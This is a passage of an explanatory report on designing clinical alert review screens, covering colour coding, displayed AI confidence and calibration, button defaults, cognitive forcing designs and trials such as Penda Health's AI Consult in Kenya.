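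The US rule for airliner cockpits, 14 CFR 25.1322, assigns colours to alerts according to what the crew must do. Red is for warnings, which the crew must notice and act on immediately. Amber or yellow is for cautions, which they must notice immediately but can act on later. Less urgent advisories can have any colour except red or green. The rule also limits other uses of red, amber and yellow in the cockpit so that they keep their meaning.

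Neither text was written for kidney-alert review screens. But nurses who work among monitors all day have learned that red means "act now", and a red label for low confidence or poor data would conflict with that habit.

Criterion 1.4.1 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) prohibits using colour as the only visual means of conveying information. About 1 in 12 men and 1 in 200 women of northern European descent have a colour-vision deficiency, which usually makes some reds and greens hard to tell apart. In a group of 20 male reviewers from that population, there is about an 82% chance that at least one has such a deficiency. Putting a word or a distinct shape next to the colour solves most of this problem and also helps anyone who prints the screen in black and white.

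### A separate channel for each meaning

These standards suggest using colour for severity and finding other ways to show certainty and data quality. For patients B and C, the display could look like this:

| Meaning | Channel | Patient B | Patient C |
|---|---|---|---|
| How serious | Colour and the stage in words | Red, "Stage 3" | Yellow, "Stage 1 if baseline is right" |
| How sure | A number in plain text, without colour | "Specialists confirm about 4 in 10 alerts like this" | "No estimate, baseline missing" |
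| How good the data are | Outline, icon and a short note | Solid outline | Broken outline, gap icon, "Baseline missing, 80 assumed" |

Patient D would get a grey striped box that reads "Not assessed: no earlier result". Without the words, a grey mark could puzzle reviewers, as it did the Dutch user. Green would appear only if the rule had run on complete data and found no rise. Even then, "no rise found" is safer than "OK", because the patient may be ill in some other way.

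This code's three items take longer to read than one light, so it suits a reviewer with a few minutes better than a nurse responding to an alarm. It also makes B's alert red even though that alert is more likely to be wrong than right, and too many red alerts like that would cause alert fatigue. A designer could use certainty to decide whether an alert interrupts the reviewer or waits in a list, and keep colour for severity.

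Someone also has to decide what counts as red. AmbuFlex, a public organisation in Denmark, runs symptom questionnaires for hospital patients. *A generic and adaptable model of developing, implementing, and maintaining patient-reported outcomes* (Schougaard, Jessen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a group of clinicians marks each possible answer as green, yellow or red, depending on what they consider important to act on. They rely mainly on clinical experience, and on established thresholds where these exist. AmbuFlex has put 90 such systems into use since 2011, and the paper still lists disagreement about the colours as a barrier. Reviewers can settle some of these disagreements by writing down the action for each colour, as the cockpit rule does. If two colours lead to the same action, one is probably unnecessary.

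*Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* reports no clear consensus on how many severity levels drug-interaction alerts should have or what to call them. The companies that supply the interaction lists also rate severity for a generic situation, since they know nothing about the individual patient. A red label therefore shows how severe the interaction is in general, and the danger to a particular patient may be much smaller.

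### Severity levels on drug alerts and hospital charts

The most quoted evidence for severity levels is *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009). It compared two hospitals, only one of which sorted its drug-interaction alerts by severity. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* reports that, in this study, clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts in the hospital with levels and 34% in the one without.

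That is a large difference, but a rate of exactly 100% suggests that clinicians could not override the alert. Hospitals often make the highest level a "hard stop", which blocks the order until the clinician changes it. If that happened here, the rate reflects the block and is weak evidence on whether seeing an alert's severity helps people judge it. Two hospitals can also differ in many other ways.

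A severity label alone doesn't guarantee a response. In the teaching hospital where prescribers overrode most "very severe" alerts, pharmacists reviewed some of the overrides and made a recommendation in only 3.2% of them, so most of the overrides were probably reasonable. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* also found that a single combination of two kinds of blood thinner caused 49.8% of the alerts. When one routine combination causes about half of the alerts in the top category, prescribers have little reason to take that category seriously.

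Hospital observation charts are closer to a review screen. Nurses use them to record pulse, blood pressure and other vital signs, and many have coloured bands for abnormal values. Preece, Hill and colleagues (2012), in *Supporting the detection of patient deterioration*, asked 45 doctors and nurses and 46 novices to find abnormal values on six charts of differing design quality. Each person completed eight trials with each chart. Half the trials contained an abnormal value, so errors could be false alarms as well as misses.

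A later experiment, *A human factors approach to observation chart design*, also used 48 trials and compared a new user-friendly chart with charts that some participants already used at work. People made significantly fewer errors and responded faster with the new chart, even if they were used to one of the others. Being used to a poor alert screen is therefore a weak reason to keep it. But the charts differed in layout as well as colour, so the result can't show how much the colours helped.

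*Observation chart design features affect the detection of patient deterioration* (2016) tested several design features in combination to try to separate these effects. Novices found abnormal values faster when coloured bands built into the chart showed the scoring ranges than when they had to consult a separate table. This is probably the best evidence that colour helps people spot abnormal values, though the bands also put the scoring ranges in a more convenient place.

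Staff who spot a red value still have to act on it. *The efficacy of the current adult observation chart*, an audit of 194 patients' charts at a Birmingham hospital, found that staff had documented an action for only 3 of 11 red observations. For single amber observations, they documented an action in 21% of cases and increased the frequency of observations in 67%. Some staff may have acted without writing it down, and 11 red observations is a very small sample. A chart also can't colour a value that nobody recorded, and the audit found that 25% of patients had an incomplete set of observations.

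### Grading alerts by likelihood

Severity levels rank cases by how much harm could follow, while likelihood alarms rank them by how likely the alarm is to be right. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested likelihood alarms on people who followed a moving target while watching a set of numbers for a signal. A simulated monitor indicated how likely a signal was, using either a coloured light or a spoken message. The graded alarms helped people divide their attention between the tasks and did not necessarily add to their mental load. Since one version used speech, the benefit seems to come from the grading rather than the colour.

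Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared graded alarms with on/off alarms, again while participants did a second task. With graded alarms, participants trusted the system more, followed its alarms more often and did better at both tasks. They did best when they could also check an alarm against the underlying data. This suggests that a kidney alert should show the likelihood alongside the baseline and blood results, not in place of them.

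The kidney example shows why grading can help busy reviewers. Suppose the system divides the 1,000 alerts into 500 "likely" ones, of which 50 are wrong, and 500 "possible" ones, of which 350 are wrong. The reviewers have time to check only 500 alerts thoroughly. If they pick at random, they will check about 200 of the 400 wrong alerts, but if they choose the "possible" group, they will check 350. The 50 wrong alerts in the "likely" group then become harder to catch, because reviewers have good reason to look at that group less closely.

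### Calibration

Confidence cues depend on the likelihoods being accurate. In a calibrated system, about 90% of the alerts marked as 90% likely turn out to be right. Suppose a hospital shows a "high confidence, 90%" label on 300 alerts, but only 70% of them are right. Reviewers who believe the label expect 30 errors but face 90. If they skim these alerts, they will wrongly accept many of the 60 extra errors. Understating confidence is less dangerous, but if alerts labelled "low confidence" are nearly always right, reviewers waste time on them and may reject some that they should have confirmed.

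A good likelihood has to be calibrated, and it also has to separate right alerts from wrong ones. In the kidney example, 600 of 1,000 alerts are right, so a system that printed "60%" on every alert would be perfectly calibrated but would not help reviewers tell which ones were right.

A confidence label can also be right on average but badly wrong for one group of patients. Suppose 500 alerts are labelled 90%. The system is right for 392 of the 400 patients with a recent baseline (98%), but for only 58 of the 100 with an assumed baseline. Overall, it is right for 450 of the 500, or 90%, so checking all the alerts together wouldn't reveal the problem. The confidence label doesn't warn reviewers about the second group, which is another reason to show data quality separately.

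Colouring the likelihoods also means deciding where each colour starts. If green starts at 80%, an alert at 81% looks the same as one at 99% and very different from one at 79%. Showing a number avoids this, although "81%" suggests a precision that few systems have. A rough frequency, such as "about 8 in 10", is probably a fair compromise.

### Tests of displayed confidence

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) tested colour-coded confidence in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*. Participants compared products with the help of a language model, and many relied on its answers when they were wrong. In a second experiment, some participants saw answers with colours that marked how confident the model was in particular details. They spotted wrong information substantially more often and made more accurate decisions. This is encouraging for reviewers of AI-written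 text, because the colours show which details to check. However, the experiment compared coloured text only with plain text, so underlining or a written note might have worked just as well.

*Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that more closely resembled alert review. Thirty pharmacists compared images of filled medicine bottles with reference images and accepted or rejected each one. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles without AI and 100 with it, and 24 of every 100 contained the wrong medicine.

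Half of the pharmacists saw only a panel with a green tick or a red cross for the pills' imprint, colour, shape and score line. The other half also saw a chart of the AI's uncertainty. To make it, the software ran the image through the model 50 times, each time with a random selection of the model's connections switched off. If the 50 results agreed, the chart showed a tall green peak, and if they disagreed, it was flat and multicoloured. The panel therefore gave the AI's conclusion and the chart gave its confidence, much like the separate channels above. (Green still had two meanings on the same screen, a match in the panel and high confidence in the chart.)

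Pharmacists who saw the uncertainty generally decided faster, and seeing it protected them against advice to approve a wrongly filled bottle. Those who saw only the panel took longer than without AI, and bad advice lowered their accuracy.

Pharmacists may have used the chart as a final check, since eye-tracking showed it was the last thing they looked at in 50.6% of the trials that included it. With the chart, they also looked at the filled pills for a median of 0.92 seconds, compared with 0.80 seconds when they had only the panel. Tsai and colleagues treat the extra time as a mental burden and favour the simpler display. That seems the wrong conclusion from their results, because looking at the pills is the pharmacist's job, and a designer would want a display that makes people look longer when the AI may be wrong.

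It is less clear how far this carries over to real pharmacies. The model is normally right 98.46% of the time, but the researchers added errors until it was right in only 79% of trials. A pharmacist who meets a wrong suggestion once in 65 bottles may soon stop looking at the chart. The study also can't separate the effect of the colours from that of the rest of the chart, since a tall peak and a flat one look different even in grey.

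Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared confidence levels with five other aids. The 108 participants answered 20 questions about planning meals for people with diabetes. They answered each question alone, then with the AI's suggestion, and finally with the suggestion and one of the six aids. Eighteen people tested each aid. At the second step, before seeing an aid, participants who were given a wrong suggestion abandoned 94 of the 203 answers they had got right on their own.

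In the group with confidence levels, participants saw the AI's confidence beside an estimate of their own. Their accuracy rose significantly (p = 0.004), but their trust in the AI did not. The paper is inconsistent about which other aids worked, naming text explanations in its abstract but visual ones in its results section.

Higher accuracy doesn't prove that people relied on the AI more sensibly, though. The AI's suggestions were right for 77.5% of the answers, so people who followed it more often would also have scored better. Participants also saw each question three times, and some may have improved because they had longer to think. The confidence levels were numbers, so the result supports showing confidence but not any particular colour for it.

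### AI Consult in Kenya

The largest test of a traffic-light display in real care took place at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has shorter training than a doctor and works largely unsupervised. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes Penda's tool, AI Consult, which sends the officer's notes to the language model GPT-4o each time the officer finishes an important field. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

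A green tick means the model found no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. A red concern appears as a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The tick, bell and pop-up differ in shape and behaviour, so the design doesn't rely on colour alone. Penda added the green tick after clinicians in tests without it kept waiting in case an alert was still coming.

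The colours combine several meanings. Penda defines red as a high probability or severity of harm, which merges the model's confidence with the seriousness of the problem. Penda also gave the model examples to ensure that missing vital signs would trigger red, so the same pop-up can mean that the treatment is dangerous or that nobody has recorded a temperature. Both may justify an interruption, but the officer has to read the text to tell which applies.

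An alert's colour can differ from the seriousness of the illness, as a case in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) shows. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought that a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow box prompted her to check his heart because his pulse was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect that may need surgery. Yellow was a reasonable colour for a gap in the notes, but an officer in a hurry could have taken it as a rating of the child's illness and left the box unopened.

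In early tests, gaps in patients' histories also triggered too many red alerts. Asking for the missing details wasn't unreasonable, but officers would have had to change the way they worked too much to provide them all, so Penda chose a more lenient threshold. This surely reduced alert fatigue, but a note with gaps can now get a green tick, and an officer who doesn't know the threshold may think the tick means the history is complete.

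Korom and colleagues then compared the final colours with the judgement of independent physicians, who read the notes without knowing which officers had used the tool. The table gives the share of visits in which the physicians found a clinically meaningful error.

| Part of the visit | Final colour red | Final colour yellow | Final colour green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
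| Investigations | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

For history, diagnosis and treatment, the colours rank the visits correctly. For investigations, such as blood tests, they carry no useful information, because errors were about equally common under every colour. Green doesn't rule out errors even where the ranking works, since the physicians found one in a third of the treatments with a green tick. They often disagreed about what was an error, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But to describe these colours accurately, a screen would need different wording for each part of the visit, and "no concerns" would be too strong for treatment.

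The rollout covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues found that officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of these officers' patients were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

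The first weeks of the rollout are the most informative about the display itself. The software also ran silently for officers without access and recorded the colours they would have seen. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with at least one red concern unresolved, so seeing the colours made little difference. Penda then made the software faster, coached the officers and showed each of them how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The share fell to 20% among officers with access and stayed at about 40% among those without.

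Some officers may have missed the early alerts because the system was slow, so this doesn't prove that the colours were useless. It does suggest that much of the later improvement came from speed, training and attention from managers. Ranking staff by unresolved red alerts is also risky, because an officer can clear a red alert by changing a correct decision to match the model, and the ranking would count this as an improvement.

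Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) later reported a randomised trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. It assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms, a missed diagnosis and death. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without AI.

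After adjustment for differences among clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a 95% range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reverses the direction of the raw figures, which is possible because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics; one clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other. The trial is therefore compatible with a modest benefit or none. Bilal Mateen, one of its authors, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

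A panel of independent family doctors judged that officers with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 91.8% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers had to acknowledge each red pop-up, but they followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

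These results can't isolate the effect of colour, because officers in the comparison group had no access to AI Consult. Any benefit could have come from the advice, the timing or the pop-ups. To test the colours, Penda would have to give both groups the same advice at the same moment and change only the colour coding.

Comparing the tool with its earlier version doesn't solve this either. That version had no traffic lights, and officers had to press a button to get advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations that used the earlier version. They found potentially harmful advice in 115 (7.8%), and in 67 of those the officer had adopted at least part of it. The later panel judged 4.2% of alerts unsafe or inappropriate, but it reviewed only red alerts, while the earlier review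 covered long answers about the whole consultation. Penda had also changed the instructions to the model, the length of the advice and when it appeared, so the lower figure could be due to any of these.

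## Arranging the choice to confirm, correct or refer

Clinical officers in the Kenyan trial had to acknowledge every red pop-up, but they followed the advice fully in only about a fifth of cases, so a click showed little more than that someone had closed the alert. The controls still matter because they determine how much work each answer takes, and a reviewer with 40 alerts left will often choose the easiest one. The order of information on the screen also affects whether reviewers form an opinion before they see the system's.

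### Defaults and steps

Suppose the kidney alert opens with "Confirm" already selected, and pressing Enter saves the answer and brings up the next patient. Confirming takes one keystroke, while correcting means opening a menu, choosing "Reject", picking a reason and pressing "Submit". Some reviewers will then accept wrong alerts by pressing Enter without deciding anything, and nobody can later tell these answers from considered confirmations. Preselecting "Reject" would lead to careless rejections instead, which could leave an injury untreated. It seems safest to preselect nothing and make confirming, correcting and referring take the same number of steps.

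Extra steps can also stop people from doing what they have decided to do. In *Applying human factors principles to alert design increases efficiency*, Russ, Zillich and colleagues (2014) watched 20 prescribers at a US veterans' hospital use a copy of its drug-alert screen and a redesigned version. To cancel a drug from the last alert on the old screen, prescribers had to tick a box marked "Cancel" and then press a button marked "Cancel Checked Order(s)". Twelve of the 20 said aloud that they wanted to cancel or stop a drug but never pressed the button, so the order went through. The copy lacked an error message that the live system would have shown. Two prescribers thought the tick box marked the drugs they were ordering.

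The redesign moved "Accept order" and "Cancel order" further apart to prevent accidental clicks, but two prescribers then pressed "Cancel" when they meant to go ahead. Russ and colleagues suspect this happened because people expect the lower right corner of a screen to mean "next". On a kidney alert, "Cancel" could mean rejecting the assessment or leaving the review, so buttons such as "Kidney injury", "No kidney injury" and "Can't tell yet" would be clearer.

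### Reasons and second signatures

Requiring a reason only for corrections gives reviewers a small incentive to confirm. Marcilly and colleagues recommend requiring a reason for overriding at least the most critical drug alerts. They advise against free text and suggest a list of three or four reasons, five at most, each one or two words long. For the kidney alert, the reasons might be "wrong baseline", "on dialysis", "chronic disease" and "sample error". Because each reason is something the reviewer has to have found, the list also discourages rejecting an alert on a hunch.

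Designers could even out the effort by asking reviewers who confirm to mark which value they checked. Some will mark one without looking, but the question at least reminds them that there was something to check.

In the redesigned drug alert, the "Accept" button stayed grey until the prescriber entered a reason. Three of the 20 prescribers couldn't get past their first alert without help, possibly because they thought the grey button meant that overriding was forbidden. Keeping the button active and showing a message if the reason is missing would avoid this.

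Reasons also help the next person who opens the record. A doctor who sees "rejected: on dialysis" doesn't have to repeat the review. Marcilly and colleagues recommend showing prescribers' reasons to nurses and pharmacists, and cite a system that showed them to no one. The people who maintain the rule can study the reasons too.

Requiring supervisor approval influences the choice much more strongly. If only rejections need approval, as for the mandatory cases in Allegheny, a reviewer who doubts the assessment has to convince a second person and perhaps wait for them. That may be justified for a stage 3 kidney alert, where a wrongful correction could do serious harm, but for a stage 1 alert it would mostly encourage reviewers to confirm. Russ and colleagues cite a drug-interaction alert that was so hard to override that it delayed treatment. They also cite a simulation in which the error rate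 was 3.6 times higher with alerts that prescribers could ignore than with alerts they had to respond to. These results support a screen that requires an answer without making any of the answers difficult to give.

### Repairing a wrong input

Suppose a patient has a creatinine of 150 and an assumed baseline of 80, and the reviewer finds an old letter with a result of 115. If the screen offers only "Reject", the reviewer can dismiss today's alert, but the assumed baseline of 80 stays in the system. If tomorrow's result is 152, the ratio is 1.90 and the same alert fires again.

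A better screen lets the reviewer enter 115 with its date and source, then reruns the rule. The ratio falls to 1.30, below the threshold. This makes correction easier, and the reviewer immediately sees whether the faulty value mattered. The software should also rerun the exclusions and the 48-hour comparison, because the new value could change more than one condition.

An interface that makes data easy to correct also makes it easy to remove an inconvenient value. In the alert with a creatinine of 124, deleting the earlier result of 71 lowers the ratio from 1.55 to 1.48, and a reviewer in a hurry could delete it just to clear the case. The system should keep the original value, prompt the reviewer for a reason for excluding it, show the old and new assessments side by side, and leave the final decision to the reviewer.

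### Letting the reviewer say "cannot tell"

If a screen had only two buttons, a reviewer would have to guess about patients like the 445 whom the Scottish kidney specialist could not classify. Many would probably confirm the alert because that feels safer than dismissing it, and the record would then show a confirmed injury that nobody had established.

A third button for referring a case helps only if someone later reviews the case. Marcilly and colleagues recommend that clinicians be able to send an alert to a colleague or delay it for a set time. They found systems in which users could not retrieve a delayed alert.

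People may also ignore the option to refer a case. *How Regrouping Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry Layout Influences Physicians’ Prescription* reports a crossover trial of two layouts for drug-ordering alerts, in which participants postponed only seven alerts in total and 15 participants never pressed the postpone button. Other reviewers may refer every awkward case without looking at it. Asking them what information is missing ("repeat creatinine", "dialysis status") adds a few seconds to a referral and gives the next person a place to start.

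### The redesigned medication alerts

Russ and colleagues also tested whether the new alerts improved prescribing. The 14 physicians, four pharmacists and two nurse practitioners worked through three invented patient cases twice, once with each design, at least two weeks apart. Half used the new design first. The alerts covered allergies, drug interactions and poor kidney function, and a pharmacist compared each response with a list of right and wrong actions prepared in advance.

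With the new design, the median number of prescribing errors fell from 4 to 2, out of a possible 11. In the scenario used for timing, median time spent on alerts fell from 85 to 56 seconds. Perceived workload fell only slightly, from 38.6 to 36.0 on a 100-point scale. The prescribers had used the hospital's system for an average of 7.5 years and had no training on the new design, so familiarity should have favoured the old one.

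The redesign as a whole did well, but the researchers changed many things at once. They replaced paragraphs with a table, showed each alert once where the old system showed most of them twice, removed scrolling, and added details such as the patient's past reactions to a drug. Scrolling alone had hidden 19 alerts from six prescribers, including two valid warnings of critical interactions. Some of the improvement may come from people seeing those alerts. Some may come from new information, because neither the old screen nor the mock patient record listed which drugs to avoid in patients with poor kidney function. As Russ and colleagues acknowledge, the study can't separate these effects. A hospital that copied only the table might therefore get most of the benefit or none of it.

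The prescribers were poor judges of the change. They preferred the new alerts but rated their own performance about the same with both designs.

Counting clicks can also mislead. In the trial of two layouts, participants using one layout opened an average of 7.10 alerts and rejected 0.67; with the other, they opened 4.35 and rejected 1.86. Those differences were significant, but the number of prescriptions they corrected (2.90 and 2.33) did not differ significantly.

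### Three orders of work

A screen that shows the assessment first is quick to use, but the reviewer then reads the evidence already knowing the conclusion it is meant to support. An evidence-first screen shows the creatinine results, their dates and any flags before the assessment. A stricter version requires the reviewer to record a judgement before seeing the assessment and lets them revise it afterwards.

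Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, meant to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. They recruited 260 people online and analysed the answers of 199. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. One design showed the AI's suggestion only after a click, another made people wait 30 seconds for it, and the third asked for their own answer first. Other participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note when the AI was unsure.

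| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs clearly reduced blind acceptance, though people still did far worse on these questions than those who had no AI. The last row is less encouraging. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that when it was right, people chose correctly roughly 72% of the time if they saw the suggestion at once, and 67% with forcing. Buçinca and colleagues did not test this difference, but it suggests that forcing may have prevented some wrongful acceptances while causing more wrongful corrections.

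The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer recording a judgement over showing the evidence for a while. A click or a short delay is also much easier for designers to add than a step for recording a judgement.

Despite the improvement, participants were slightly less satisfied with the forcing designs. They rated them as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Trust in the AI and willingness to use the system often were also a little lower, though neither difference was significant. Across the individual ratings, people who trusted and liked their system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a designer who picks the best-liked version could easily pick one that leaves users worse at handling the AI's errors.

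The benefit was also uneven. Among people who enjoy demanding mental work, the share who got the whole replacement right despite wrong advice rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups improved about equally at choosing which ingredient to remove.

Later tests have given mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding mental work. In another experiment, people who saw only part of the AI's solution relied less on wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, but showing the complete solution reduced this reliance further. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*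 (2026) warns that too much disruption can raise mental effort and make people perform worse. People who record their own answer first may still abandon it. In the diabetes meal-planning experiment, people gave up nearly half of their right answers when the AI then suggested a wrong one.

A reviewer who opens a case in the kidney queue already knows that the rule fired, which is a difficulty the meal task did not have. The screen can hide the stage and the estimated likelihood until the reviewer has answered, but the judgement would be fully independent only if the queue also contained patients without alerts.

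### AI help from the start or as a later check

Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) gave professionals a similar choice in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*. They asked eight professional scorers to mark arousals, brief disturbances of sleep visible in brain activity, in sleep recordings. An AI highlighted places where an arousal probably began. In two sessions the scorers had its help from the start, and in the other two they marked the recording alone and then used the AI to check their work. The help was either opaque, with highlights only, or transparent, with confidence scores and the signals that had influenced the AI most.

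Each session covered about three hours of one patient's sleep. The table shows F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed and false arousals, measured against the hospital's routine scoring. The AI had learned from the same kind of scoring.

| AI help | Median time | Scorers with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start, opaque | 18 min | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| From the start, transparent | 36 min | 0.54 | 0.64 |
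| Later check, opaque | 38 min | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Later check, transparent | 66 min | 0.59 | 0.66 |

Kraft and colleagues conclude that transparent help works best as a later check, where it beat opaque help by about 30%. That 30% compares the scorers' results as a share of the AI's own (0.90 with transparent help and 0.69 with opaque help). The scorers' actual F1 was about 13% higher with transparent help (0.59 versus 0.52). Each kind of help was also tested on a different patient, the same one for all eight scorers, so the difference may partly reflect whose sleep was easier to score.

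The benefit of AI help also depends on whose scoring counts as correct. In the later-check sessions, F1 against the hospital's scoring rose from 0.42 without AI to 0.56 with it. Against a consensus built from the scorers' own unaided work and the hospital's, F1 was 0.57 with or without AI. With AI, the scorers found more of the consensus arousals but also marked more false ones. Experts often disagree about arousals, so both standards are open to dispute, but the AI seems to have led people to score more like the scorers it learned from.

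In the later check, scorers added many of the AI's suggestions but rarely deleted their own marks. Half of them deleted nothing when the help was transparent, and only one person deleted anything when it was opaque. A reviewer who judges a kidney alert alone before seeing the assessment may likewise use it to add findings but seldom to withdraw one.

One scorer relied on the AI much more than the others. In the later checks, this person accepted most of its suggestions, which cut missed arousals from 20 to 1 but raised false ones from 156 to 236, measured against the consensus. With opaque help from the start, the same scorer looked only at the highlighted places and finished in 5 minutes, against a median of 18. The AI missed 18% of the arousals over that patient's whole night, and a scorer who checks only the highlighted places cannot find those. Yet this scorer's total count was the closest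 to the hospital's in that session, because the AI happened to do well on that recording, so a manager who looked only at speed and totals would have considered this person's work exemplary.

The default was cautious, since any suggestion a scorer ignored was left out of the result. This default didn't prevent the over-reliance, so leaving the "Confirm" button unselected won't either, though it should still stop accidental confirmations.

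Six of the eight scorers preferred having help from the start. They also rated their trust in the transparent AI at 8.8 out of 10 and their confidence in their own manual scoring at 8.4. Transparent help took longer, but the extra time may shrink with practice, since the study required participants to engage with the explanations.

### What people ask for when they oversee an AI

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), 12 people with experience of grading student work checked an AI's grades and then designed their ideal screen on paper. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Most began by regrading every answer themselves, which they found slow and frustrating. One said the layout of the answers had brought back old grading habits.

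All four groups wanted to sort or group the answers so they could focus on the important ones, such as those from students just below the pass mark. One participant wanted to start where the AI was least confident. Some groups asked for reminders to take a break or to stop after a certain time. Participants also wanted to know who was responsible for a mistake and to discuss odd cases with colleagues.

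Two groups removed the accept and reject buttons for individual tests and kept only one button to finish the whole task. That would suit checking a sample. On a kidney queue, it would confirm alerts that nobody had responded to, so unopened alerts would look the same as checked ones. One of the two groups also separated finding errors from fixing them. Participants also proposed asking the AI to grade again instead of changing marks by hand. For a fixed rule, correcting the input and rerunning the calculation is a safe way to do this, but a language model asked to try again might also change parts that were right.

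One participant had concentrated on answers with full marks because that seemed efficient, but felt bad about taking points away from students. Reviewers of benefit claims might be similarly reluctant to make a correction that would cost someone money. These wishes come from 12 people aged 20 to 32 after a short exercise, and Faas and colleagues did not test whether any of the designs helped people find errors.

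### Working out the time available

Reviewing 1,000 kidney alerts at two minutes each takes about 33 hours. If flags lead reviewers to open the original record in 300 cases, at three more minutes each, that adds 15 hours, for a total of about 48.

A hospital that adds the flags but no staff time still has only 2,000 minutes for review. The records take 900 minutes, leaving 1,100 for the first look at 1,000 alerts, or 66 seconds each. The 100 errors that no flag can show would then get about half as much review time as before.

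Other safeguards also take staff time. A 30-second wait before every assessment adds more than eight hours, or two and a half if it applies only to the 300 flagged cases. A supervisor who spends two minutes on each of the 230 corrections in the example needs nearly eight more hours. But a link that opens the exact blood result would save 10 of the 15 hours if it cut the three minutes to one.

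## Testing whether the cues improve review

A hospital that spends 15 extra hours on flags for every 1,000 alerts will want the flags to improve decisions. Before launch, it can test whether they do by giving past alerts with known answers to two groups of reviewers, one with the new cues and one without.

### Setting up the test

The team first restores each patient's record to its state when the alert fired. Kidney specialists then judge whether the alert was right, using the full notes and later blood results that the reviewers won't see. They will fail to classify some cases, as the Scottish specialist did. Those cases are worth keeping, because reviewers should refer them. In the other cases, the team should count referrals separately from wrong decisions, since referring an alert that the reviewer could have settled from the record wastes time but isn't wrong.

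The test needs four types of case: incorrect alerts with a flag, incorrect alerts without one, correct alerts with a flag, and correct alerts without one. Almost any flag would seem effective in a test that contained only flagged incorrect alerts. The flagged correct alerts show how often a flag leads reviewers to reject a correct alert, and the unflagged incorrect alerts show whether reviewers check less carefully when there is no flag.

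Past records may contain few known unflagged errors, so the team will probably have to seed some. It could swap another patient's creatinine result into the record of a patient with healthy kidneys, as if someone had mixed up two blood tubes. A reviewer could still catch the error if the other blood results don't fit.

Each seeded error should also appear equally often on both screens, so that neither screen gets the harder cases. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, people checked AI-written plans and drafts for five tasks. They judged the three tasks with planted errors less accurately than the two without, but the errors were in the same three tasks for everyone, so those tasks may simply have been harder.

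Researchers should choose at random which reviewers get the cues, because volunteers for a new screen may be unusually keen or careful. Both groups need the same instructions and time per alert as in the real job. The share of wrong alerts should be close to the real one, since people who expect many errors may look harder for them.

With enough staff, a third group could test a different use of the extra hours. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary AI advice with a method in which a person and the AI judge each case separately and a second person decides the cases on which they disagree. Using recorded decisions from 10 datasets, they calculated that the second method would be right 4.45 percentage points more often. It would need the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. When the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary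 advice, so a hospital worried mainly about wrongful acceptances should test the method before adopting it.

### Preference, trust and speed

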